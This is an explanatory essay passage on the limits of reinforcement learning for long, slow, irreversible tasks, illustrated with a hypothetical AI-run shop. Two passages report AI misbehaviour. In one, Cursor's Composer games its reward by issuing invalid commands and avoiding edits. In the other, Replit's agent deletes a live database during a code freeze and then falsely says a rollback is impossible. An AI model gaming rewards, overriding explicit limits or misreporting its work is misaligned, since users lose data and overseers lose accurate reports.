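The same essay concedes that a few bits of information can change a model only slightly, so reinforcement learning works on models that are already strong and couldn't teach language from scratch. Before reinforcement learning, developers use *mid-training*, in which they continue training the model to predict text, but on examples that resemble the behaviour they want, until it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary reinforcement learning stalls when the starting model almost never succeeds.

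Researchers also disagree about how quickly the benefits of reinforcement learning diminish. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when the model answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on this scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. The bit count can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't determine how quickly returns diminish. If every token taught a ten-thousandth as much throughout training, training would cost 10,000 times more, but a tenfold increase in spending would still buy the same improvement. Returns worsen if episodes get longer as training goes on, because each result then requires more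 tokens.

So the answer to Ord is persuasive for maths, but it relies on irrelevant effects cancelling out over hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a shop that supplies one result a year can't provide that many.

### Whether a longer horizon requires more episodes

The bit count also leaves out what the agent observes during the episode. If an agent running a shop raises the price of candles and sales fall, it can learn something about demand for candles long before the year ends. An algorithm that uses such observations can learn far more from one episode than the policy gradient extracts from the final score.

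In 2018, the known guarantees on how many episodes such an algorithm needs barely depended on the horizon, although most researchers considered long tasks very hard. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty. One common assumption was that no single step could earn more than an equal share of the total reward, which rules out a shop that gets its whole score on the last day. They asked whether anyone could prove, without such assumptions, that a longer horizon requires more episodes.

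Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, answered that it needn't cost many more. They considered a task with |S| possible states, |A| possible actions in each, and H steps per episode. Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 over an episode, however long it is. The aim is a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs at most about

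|S|⁵ |A|⁴ (log H)³ / ε³

episodes. Going from 18 steps to 18,000 multiplies this by less than 40. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured that the number would grow at least in proportion to the horizon, which would make the factor 1,000.

The proof has two main ideas. The first is to draw up a finite list of policies that is sure to include a nearly optimal one for any task of this size. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed depends on the logarithm of its size, which grows slowly with the horizon. The second is to reuse experience. Each time the agent takes an action in some state, it records what happened next. Once it has enough records, it can string them together to work out how a different policy would have fared, without running that policy. A longer episode also produces more records, which helps to offset its length.

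The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. For a toy shop with 10 states, 5 actions and an ε of 0.1, it comes to over 60 billion episodes before counting the logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound, which no algorithm can beat, is |S||A|/ε² up to a constant, or about 5,000 episodes in this example. Zhang, Ji and Du soon narrowed the gap in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* They measured *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Their algorithm's regret was close to the best possible in problems where each episode consists of a single choice.

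For a real shop, the records are useful only if the same states keep coming back and the agent can recognise them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a shop give over a million possible states, and a shop where the landlord is ill, the street is closed and a rival has just opened may never be in that position again. The problem is worse if the whole score arrives on the last day, because the final state must then include everything from the year that affects the profit for the mathematics to hold. Both the upper and the lower bound grow with the number of states and actions, and an open goal involves especially many of both.

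The theorems also bound the number of episodes, not the elapsed time. A bound of 5,000 episodes could mean 5,000 games of chess, or 5,000 years of running a shop if each episode lasts a year, and it assumes that each episode can start afresh. Still, the results show that a large number of steps does not by itself make a task hard to learn.

### When the agent sees only the total

In the setting that Wang, Du and colleagues studied, the agent sees the reward at every step. GRPO receives only the total. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this costs. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, assumed that each step earns a reward but that the agent learns only the sum at the end. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy within about

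C · H³ / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. It doesn't need a small table of states, but it does need a family of functions, such as neural networks, that can represent the true value of each situation. C measures how hard it is to gather experience of all the situations that matter.

A thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplies this bound by a billion. But it is an upper bound for one algorithm, and whether a better algorithm could avoid this cubic growth is an open question. The bound still shows that learning from the total alone can be feasible in a large but well-structured problem.

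Their other main result is that seeing only the total reward can make learning exponentially harder. They constructed a two-step task in which the agent already knows exactly how its actions change the situation and has to learn only the rewards, which depend on *d* unknown numbers. If the agent sees the reward after each step, existing methods need about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the sum of the two rewards, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with *d*. With 50 unknown numbers and an ε of 0.1, the first figure is about 250,000. The result doesn't specify the constant in the exponent for the second figure, but if it were 1, the figure would be about 5 × 10²¹.

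The difficulty in this example comes from adding two rewards together before the agent sees them, not from length. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that shops have the same structure, but it is a good reason to give agents itemised accounts. An agent that sees the margin on each product could have a much easier problem than one that sees only the year's profit.

### Giving different steps different credit

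Several methods from 2026 are designed to recover step-by-step feedback from a single final score. Their developers mostly tested them on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products where the agent must find and buy an item matching a description.

BEACON, a method proposed by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it, and divides each attempt into segments that end at them. Every action in a completed segment earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step between the action and the milestone. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the difference to the usual GRPO advantage. An agent that heats the right object but puts it in the wrong place still gets credit for the heating.

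On ALFWorld tasks whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps, BEACON raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 53.5% to 92.9%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same situation, reached 79.5%. The researchers also report that the share of attempts the model learns from rose from 23.7% to 82.0%. This exaggerates the improvement because it counts failed attempts as useless under GRPO, although the model does learn from a failure whenever another attempt in the group succeeds.

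BEACON assumes that once the agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This is reasonable when the milestone is picking up a mug, but if it is a shop's thousandth customer, it matters a lot whether the shop attracted those customers with good service or by selling below cost. The method also credits actions by how close they are in time to the milestone, whether or not they caused it.

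HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, uses hindsight in place of milestones. After a successful attempt, the training program shows the language model the final state and calculates how probable each earlier action is, given that ending. It then divides each action's probability by the average for the attempt. If an action's probability is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, and the action gets extra credit. An action with a ratio below 1 counts as less important, but the method doesn't penalise it for that when the attempt succeeded.

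Both papers tested a 7-billion-parameter model and give the same baseline figures for GRPO:

| Method | Basis for crediting a step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final result only | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | The model's own judgement after seeing the outcome | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| BEACON | Milestones that a program detects | 94.5% | 79.7% |

An optional step in HCAPO, which spreads credit over neighbouring actions, raised its ALFWorld result to 96.9%.

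Hindsight adds no information from the environment. The final result still provides at most one bit, and the rest comes from what the model already knows about kitchens and online shopping. With that knowledge, a model can recognise that someone who wants a hot potato has to pick up the potato first. It is much less clear that a model could look back on a profitable year and tell whether the window display contributed to the profit. If it credits whatever sounds plausible, training will strengthen its existing beliefs about business, whether or not they are right.

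A good critic could score each decision in the losing year separately. Suppose it estimates a shop's chance of a profitable year at 40% before the agent switches supplier and 45% afterwards. The switch gets a credit of +0.05, whatever happens in October. If the estimate then falls from 45% to 10% because of the Christmas order, that order gets −0.35. The changes over the whole year always add up to the final result minus the first prediction, so the critic's later estimates only affect how that total is divided among the steps.

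Everything then depends on the predictions, which Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Outcomes to Steps*. They stopped agents partway through an attempt, had them try several actions from the same point, and played each one out repeatedly to see which worked best. They then checked whether an ordinary critic ranked the actions in the same order. It often did near the end of an episode, but far from the end its rankings were close to chance, even though it could still predict the overall score to some extent.

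Their own method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed, and uses changes in that estimate to credit each action. Because the estimate may be poor, SCALE also measures how reliable it is. If 40% of attempts succeed, a critic that always predicts 40% has an average squared error of 0.24. A critic with half that error gets a reliability score of 0.5. SCALE multiplies this score by a second measure of how well the predictions track the results, and when the product is close to zero, it falls back on ordinary critic training. SCALE beat the methods it was compared with in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points, which is a smaller gain than those reported for the other two methods over GRPO.

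All these tests used simulated tasks of dozens of steps that the agent can restart as often as the researchers like. Running the shop for a year involves hundreds of times as many decisions, and an ordinary critic already fails to identify which actions help within a single household chore.

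## Why long-term results are slow and few

Better credit assignment lets a system learn more from each finished episode, but it doesn't supply more episodes. If an episode is a year of running a shop, it takes a year to finish, and adding computers doesn't shorten it.

### A million attempts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a million finished attempts at a task. If the task is a proof and each attempt takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of the model can finish in 10,000 minutes, or just under a week. If the developer updates the model after every round of 1,000 attempts, that week includes 1,000 updates, and each round can build on the one before.

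A thousand copies of an AI system, each running a shop, produce 1,000 profit figures a year and need $100 million in starting capital. If the developer waits for those results before each update, the policy changes once a year, and collecting a million results takes a thousand years. A developer with $100 billion could open a million shops at once and get the results in one year, but would still have updated the policy only once.

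For comparison, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a training run of 259,200 episodes in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. Each of the 90 training steps used 90 tasks with 32 attempts at each, and the run took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors. If each episode were instead a shop run for a year, each step would need 2,880 shops, and the run would take 90 years. Fewer attempts would require fewer shops, but the agent scored 16.4 points lower with 8 attempts per task than with 32, though some of that loss may reflect having a quarter of the practice overall.

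### What more copies can't fix

Agents running a million shops can test a million ideas in the first year, but they have to wait until the second to test any idea that depends on the first year's results. If they learn in December that they overstocked for Christmas, they can't find out until the following year whether the money is better spent on a spring range.

Developers already face a small version of this problem, because episodes differ in length. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) notes that when the training program updates the policy only after a whole batch is complete, every worker waits for the slowest episode. This wastes a lot of time, since generating episodes takes 50–80% of each training step, according to *DORA* (2026). The usual remedy is *asynchronous* training, in which finished episodes go into a queue and the program uses them to update the policy while others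 are still running.

Asynchronous training causes *policy lag*, which *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes as learning from an episode that an earlier version of the policy generated. In the system that the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, the policy may change several times during an episode. The system therefore records each token's probability when the model writes it, and ignores tokens whose probability has since changed too much.

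A developer could stagger the shops in the same way, opening about 19 a week. After the first year, results would come in every week, and the developer could update the policy each time. But if each shop kept the policy it opened with, its result would measure a policy about 52 versions old. If the shops switched to each new policy as it appeared, each profit figure would reflect a mixture of 52 policies.

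The world also changes between rounds. Unlike a lemma, which stays true, a shop's results depend on rents, wages and fashions, so ten years of results come from different economic conditions. Opening more shops in the same year doesn't help, because if there is no recession that year, even a thousand profit figures contain no direct evidence about how the policy would perform in one.

Finally, copies in the same market affect each other. Suppose two copies run shops on the same street, and one offers a discount that takes $5,000 of profit from the other. The discounter ends up $10,000 ahead in a comparison, so training reinforces discounting. Once both shops offer discounts, neither takes customers from the other, and both earn less on each sale. Putting the shops in distant towns avoids this, but differences between the towns make the results noisier.

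### Telling a good policy from a lucky one

To compare two policies, a developer can give each one to a separate group of shops. A standard formula gives the number of shops needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of profit from shop to shop, and δ is the difference in average profit that the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the standard deviation is $50,000 and the better policy earns $10,000 more on average, n is 392. The comparison takes about 800 shops, $80 million in starting capital and a year. Detecting a $5,000 difference would take four times as many shops.

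Distinguishing a theorem prover that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes just under 400 attempts by each. A thousand worker processes running in parallel finish all of these attempts in ten minutes.

Better experimental design would reduce the number of shops needed. If location and size explain three quarters of the variation in profit, adjusting for them lowers the requirement to about 100 shops per policy. A training program also doesn't have to settle each comparison before it updates, because reinforcement learning can combine many weak signals. But those signals contain the same noise, and one round a year gives few chances to average it out.

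### Why human records don't fill the gap

People have run shops for centuries, so a model could in principle learn from their results instead of its own. Most of the records they left are accounts, contracts and correspondence. These contain results and some decisions, but seldom the options the owner rejected or the reasons.

Without the reasons behind decisions, the data can be misleading. Suppose a ledger shows a 20% discount in February and poor sales that month. The owner cut prices because trade was already slow, but a model trained only on the ledger may learn to associate discounts with lost customers. Failures are missing too. If 90 of 100 shops that borrow heavily close, and business books describe only the ten survivors, heavy borrowing appears to lead to success. Even a perfect diary would show only what followed from the option the owner chose.

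Software companies keep unusually good records of their work, including each change to a program and often the discussion about it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses these records to build long training episodes by chaining *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program. The agent works through them until it has used a fixed number of tokens. Chaining makes the work longer, but it doesn't add results that take months to appear, such as whether customers still use the program a year later.

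Developers can also have a strong model, the teacher, generate long records for another model to imitate. *K2-Horizon* reports that this is difficult because the teacher can't read enough text at once to write a research conversation of 512,000 tokens in one pass, and its work deteriorates well before it reaches its limit. The developers therefore had the teacher work from short summaries of its earlier findings while a program saved the full record. Until the record reached 60% of the intended length, the program also removed the types of message that prompted the teacher to finish.

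In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built thousands of such records by having Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproduce the results of published research papers. They kept the records that passed quality checks and cut them into overlapping pieces short enough for their own model to process. After training on these pieces, the model took an average of 733 turns on a test of the same kind of work, up from 115, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. The method helps a model persist with a long task, but it depends on a teacher that can already do the task and a grader that can score the work straight away.

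### Cotra's effective horizon length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much slow and noisy feedback adds to the cost of training AI. Her report on "biological anchors" forecast when developers could afford to train AI systems with transformative effects on the world. Part of the forecast was the *effective horizon length*, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes. It is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", meaning seconds of experience from the model's point of view.

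The amount of training data needed grows in proportion to the effective horizon. If judging a change takes a second of experience in one task and an hour in another, the slower task needs 3,600 times as much data for the same number of judgements. Cotra's definition covers noise, rare but important events and misleading substitute scores, as well as the time consequences take to appear, so the shop's effective horizon can be much longer than a year. In the example above, judging a change worth $10,000 took about 800 shop-years.

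The measure covers only computation, so it leaves out part of the shop's difficulty. At the earlier estimate of 18 million tokens per shop, a thousand shops produce 18 billion tokens a year, less than 0.2% of the text on which SmolLM3 trained. The developer could supply the computation for many more shop-years, but that would not make customers come back sooner. AI Futures Project illustrates the problem with a billion video games of ten hours each. A million copies of an AI system playing in parallel would finish them in a little over a year, but would need a thousand years if each game had to last a year.

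Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late, but the horizon estimates weren't the main reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was closer to 200%. The estimates of the computation required spanned so many orders of magnitude that the choice of horizon made little difference to the result. The forecast's apparent error is therefore weak evidence against the idea of an effective horizon.

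Measurements by METR, which tests AI systems, are more relevant. Its *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures what a model can do after training, whereas Cotra's measure concerns the resources training requires. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls guessing that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because METR's test contains few very long tasks and often relies on estimates of how long those tasks take a person.

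A model with a 12-hour time horizon needn't have practised on 12-hour episodes, so the rapid growth in time horizons suggests that developers found ways to teach long software tasks with less training than Cotra's proportional rule implies. Her underlying idea, that easily judged tasks take less training to learn, has held up better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on METR's set of tasks, and says the gap could plausibly be well over 100 times. The post's author had expected a gap of about four times.

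### Learning before the year is over

In the shop example so far, the policy is updated only after the annual accounts come in. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn continuously instead. These agents would learn from "streams" of experience lasting months or years and carry what they learn from one day to the next. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human-written text is running out as a source of improvement and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.

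In their proposal, rewards come from measurable events such as sales, profit, exam results or a user's resting heart rate, not from an expert's opinion of a planned action. A separate neural network could combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and the mixture could be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. The agent would also learn to predict the effects of its actions, so it could compare plans before trying one.

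Temporal difference learning, an older method that Silver and Sutton want to revive, could let an agent learn before the final result arrives. Suppose a critic predicts on Monday that a shop will make $20,000 this year. On Tuesday a supplier raises its prices, and the prediction falls to $18,000. The method immediately moves the critic's prediction for situations like Monday's towards $18,000. With daily predictions, a thousand shops could provide 365,000 such corrections a year, in addition to their 1,000 final results.

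Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk from the company General Reasoning, likewise recommend critics because they can provide a signal before an episode ends. But each early correction relies on the critic's next prediction, which may also be wrong. If the critic wrongly predicts that steep discounts will pay for themselves by winning loyal customers, Tuesday's prediction will repeat Monday's mistake, and the error will become clear only when the profit figures arrive. The earlier tests of critics are discouraging because their rankings of actions were close to chance far from the end of an episode.

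A long stream also contains more than a model can read at once. Taylor and Taylor estimate that Andrew Wiles's years of reading, notes and thought on Fermat's Last Theorem might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with about a million in a model's working context. They propose training the model to summarise what has happened and continue from the summary.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof assistant. This demonstrates the value of experience when it is easy to generate. Their health, education and business examples are proposals without results, and they acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents failed to move from simulations to open-ended reality. They also accept that physical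 experience can't be gathered faster than events happen in the world. Trials of a new drug take time even if AI designs it, for example, and they think such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, is mildly pessimistic about very long episodes. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he says models at the time generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for each training answer, while the ambitious tasks people were proposing would need 1 million to 100 million. The shop's 18 million tokens are within that higher range. He grants that pessimists have been wrong before. Many researchers thought models would need a score for each reasoning step in maths, but rewarding only the final answer worked better.

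His main objection is that reinforcement learning has always needed many interactions with a problem, and as real-world tasks get harder, developers are less able to repeat them or run them in parallel. He compares this to complex robotics, where training on the whole task from start to finish isn't the leading method. He also suspects that products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web, were trained on the component skills separately and can work for long periods because of prompting and longer running times. He bases this on OpenAI's description, which is too brief to settle the question.

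Silver and Sutton could be right that real-world signals will eventually become the main source of improvement, and Lambert could also be right that the methods he was describing can't yet use the slow ones. They disagree most about how close the missing methods are. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation, while Lambert says the breakthrough needed for models to learn continually from use is unpredictable.

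### The longest training episodes

Episodes in published training runs have since become longer, though they are still far shorter than a year. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* trained a web-search agent with up to 128 actions per episode. *QUEST* (2026) trained a research agent on episodes of up to 100 turns, some with more than 200,000 tokens, by dividing them into shorter sessions that fit in the computers' memory. After training, the agent could work for more than 200 turns. These results weaken the suspicion that developers can train only the component skills.

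The episodes are short in elapsed time. *VSearcher* (2026), which trained an agent to search with text and images, stopped each attempt after two and a half hours or 30 uses of a tool. The limit was generous partly because running so many attempts in parallel slowed them down. In *KLong*, a full attempt to reproduce a research paper could take more than 12 hours, and Liu, Ma and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. They instead stopped attempts early (for example, after two hours), had another model grade the unfinished work, and increased the time limit in stages. This raised the test score from 55.9 to 62.6.

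Companies with larger models may train on longer episodes without disclosing it, but even the most ambitious of these published examples had to cut off a task that lasts half a day. Grading unfinished work is reasonable for a research paper, because half of the code can be worth something. It is less reasonable for a new shop, because the accounts two months after opening mostly show what it spent on stock and fittings.

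### Learning from live users

Companies already train on real results when those results arrive quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its programming model Composer based on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for unexpected damage before release. The full cycle takes about five hours, so Composer could be updated about 1,750 times in the time it takes to update the shops' policy once.

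The short cycle works because users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. It also keeps policy lag low, since almost all the data come from the current version of the model. But Jackson and colleagues found the reward noisy and needed large batches to make progress. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. Training on real users avoids the need to simulate people, who are much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the code.

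Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

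They expect feedback to slow down as agents take on longer jobs and users check in only every few hours. Each user's feedback should then be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work instead of a single edit. But a user who accepts the work that afternoon can't tell the company whether it will cause a fault next year.

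## Why mistakes that cannot be undone limit trial and error

If an agent bankrupts the shop it runs in March, it gets feedback early but has no shop in April where it can apply the lesson. Trial and error requires that the learner can keep trying after a mistake, and most reinforcement learning theory assumes that it can.

### Resets and traps

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two forms that the assumption usually takes. Either each episode begins with a reset, or none of the agent's actions has irreversible effects. In the second case the world is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A flat without stairs is roughly ergodic for a robot vacuum cleaner, because the robot can drive back from wherever it has gone. A staircase adds a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover the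 lost value.

An agent running a real shop cannot start over after bankruptcy, a revoked licence or a customer's serious injury. A developer can let the agent go bankrupt in a simulator first, but this helps only with the irreversible outcomes that the simulator includes.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two doors that look the same. It earns a point a day forever behind one and nothing behind the other, and it can't come back out of either.

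If the agent could start again each morning, it would try one door, learn which was the good one and lose at most one point over 1,000 days. Without a reset, it can choose only once. Suppose it picks the left door with probability *q*. On average it earns 1,000*q* points if the left door is the good one and 1,000(1 − *q*) if the right one is. The smaller of these averages is at most 500. A better algorithm can't raise that limit, because the agent can find out which door is good only by going through one.

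Plaut and colleagues identify three ways to handle irreversible mistakes: researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help. They also point out that some guarantees in effect make the first assumption, because they compare an agent only with the best policy from the state it has already reached. By that standard, an agent behind the bad door performs perfectly, since every action there earns no reward.

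### Exploring without losing the way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) rely on the agent's prior belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. A policy has safety level δ if the agent, when recalled at a random moment, could return home with probability at least δ. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent looks for the one that explores most.

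The condition applies to whole policies because a list of forbidden states or actions isn't enough. An action can be safe once but ruinous if the agent keeps repeating it. For example, a shop may get through a slow month with one loan but go bankrupt if it takes out ten.

Part of the difficulty is computational, because deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that is quick to check, so their agent sometimes rules out moves that are safe enough. In one small example, this condition overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

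They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. The score measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps. A rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. The scores were 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. Some caution therefore helped the rover explore more, but stricter safety levels lowered the score, and safe exploration was impossible at a level of 100%.

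The rover started with height measurements taken from orbit. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), provides similar guarantees with less computation, but it must start with a set of states known to be safe. A new shop has no comparable information about what is safe, although an owner could supply some by setting a spending limit.

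### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Exploration can also be fatal in principle. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually perform optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from the current position, so even an agent in a trap can meet this lenient standard. The paper nevertheless proves that any agent that meets this standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever.

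Suppose an agent pulls a lever nine times without benefit and never pulls it again. Its experience doesn't rule out an environment where a tenth pull would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every possible environment therefore has to keep trying the lever. The same reasoning applies to every action, including dangerous ones. If an action carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only by losing access to the dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

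A sensible agent would give up the guarantee. One of the three researchers recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tested it. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by its prior probability, may also stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable. The theorem rules out one ambitious goal but leaves open how well a cautious agent can do.

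They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its rate of deferring falls to zero. But Mentee relies on the mentor to avoid the traps, and it requires calculations over all computable environments that a real machine could only approximate.

### How much help an agent needs

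Plaut, Zhu and Russell study how much help an agent needs from a mentor to avoid catastrophe. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. They also assume that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

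They first show that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid it. In the worst case, situations fall into so many unrelated groups that the agent has to guess in most of them. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. The agent asks whenever the current situation differs too much from those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

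The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward, in a world with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Over *T* steps, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and the shop's 18,000 decisions, this comes to about 11,500 questions, leaving out constants. The agent would get down to one question in ten decisions only after about 10²² decisions. These are upper bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer.

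Plaut and colleagues call the algorithm "not ready for practical usage", since it also needs complete observations and a perfect measure of similarity. They expect records of earlier decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions it would need to ask. A pretrained language model has many loosely relevant records, but no one has yet proved how much they help.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

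Small risks add up because the agent has to survive every one of them. A shop with a 0.1% chance of ruin each day survives a year with probability

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

so about 306 of 1,000 such shops would fail within the year. For 99% of them to survive, the daily risk has to be below about 1 in 36,000. At 50 important decisions a day, that is an average of 1 in 1.8 million per decision.

Showing that a policy rarely causes disasters takes many trials. If disasters have probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs enough disaster-free trials that this chance would be at most 5% if *p* were 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if one disaster occurs. The same calculation applies to fatal crashes in tests of automated cars. If each trial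 is a year of running a shop, testing 1,000 shops at once would take about 30 years, and changing the policy strictly means starting the count again.

Rare disasters also distort training. Suppose a shop saves $2,000 a year by going without insurance, but each year has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fire that would cost it $50 million in damages. The expected cost of the fire is $5,000 a year, so the shop should buy insurance. But among 1,000 uninsured shops, no such fire happens in about nine years out of ten, and the training data from those years include only the saving.

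### Undoing mistakes

Engineers look for ways to reverse an agent's mistakes, or to stop it before it makes the worst ones, and rarely try to prove that it will avoid every trap.

One approach is to train a second policy to return the agent to its starting state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite earlier work in which such reset policies could keep agents out of states they couldn't reliably leave. But the reset policy also has to learn, and in an unfamiliar place it may not learn that the agent can't get back until it has tried and failed to return it.

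Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe another approach, proposed by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2021, that estimates reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in recorded runs, the method infers that the second can't lead back to the first. Whole eggs precede broken ones, so breaking an egg looks permanent. The method can also misclassify reversible changes as permanent. For example, painting a shop's door blue would look permanent if nobody had ever repainted a blue door. The method can't learn about an irreversible event until that event appears in the records, and it has no formal guarantee of performance.

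Backups avoid the need to predict which actions are dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi, of the small company Two Much Labs, list three conditions for restoring a state exactly: a complete record of it exists, the agent can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, for example, restoring the file doesn't undo the disclosure.

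Restoring an earlier version can also do damage. In one set of tests, returning a file to its saved version erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits.

The best-known deletion by a coding agent turned out to be reversible. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software, and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent deleted his company's live database, which held thousands of entries according to Tom's Hardware, and then told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he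 got the data back. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback covers database changes. The agent's false report was also dangerous, because a user who believed it might have abandoned data that still existed.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is an example of staging, in which the agent changes a copy and the change reaches customers only after a check. A shop can stage a new price list this way, but not the signing of a lease, because there is no copy to try it on first.

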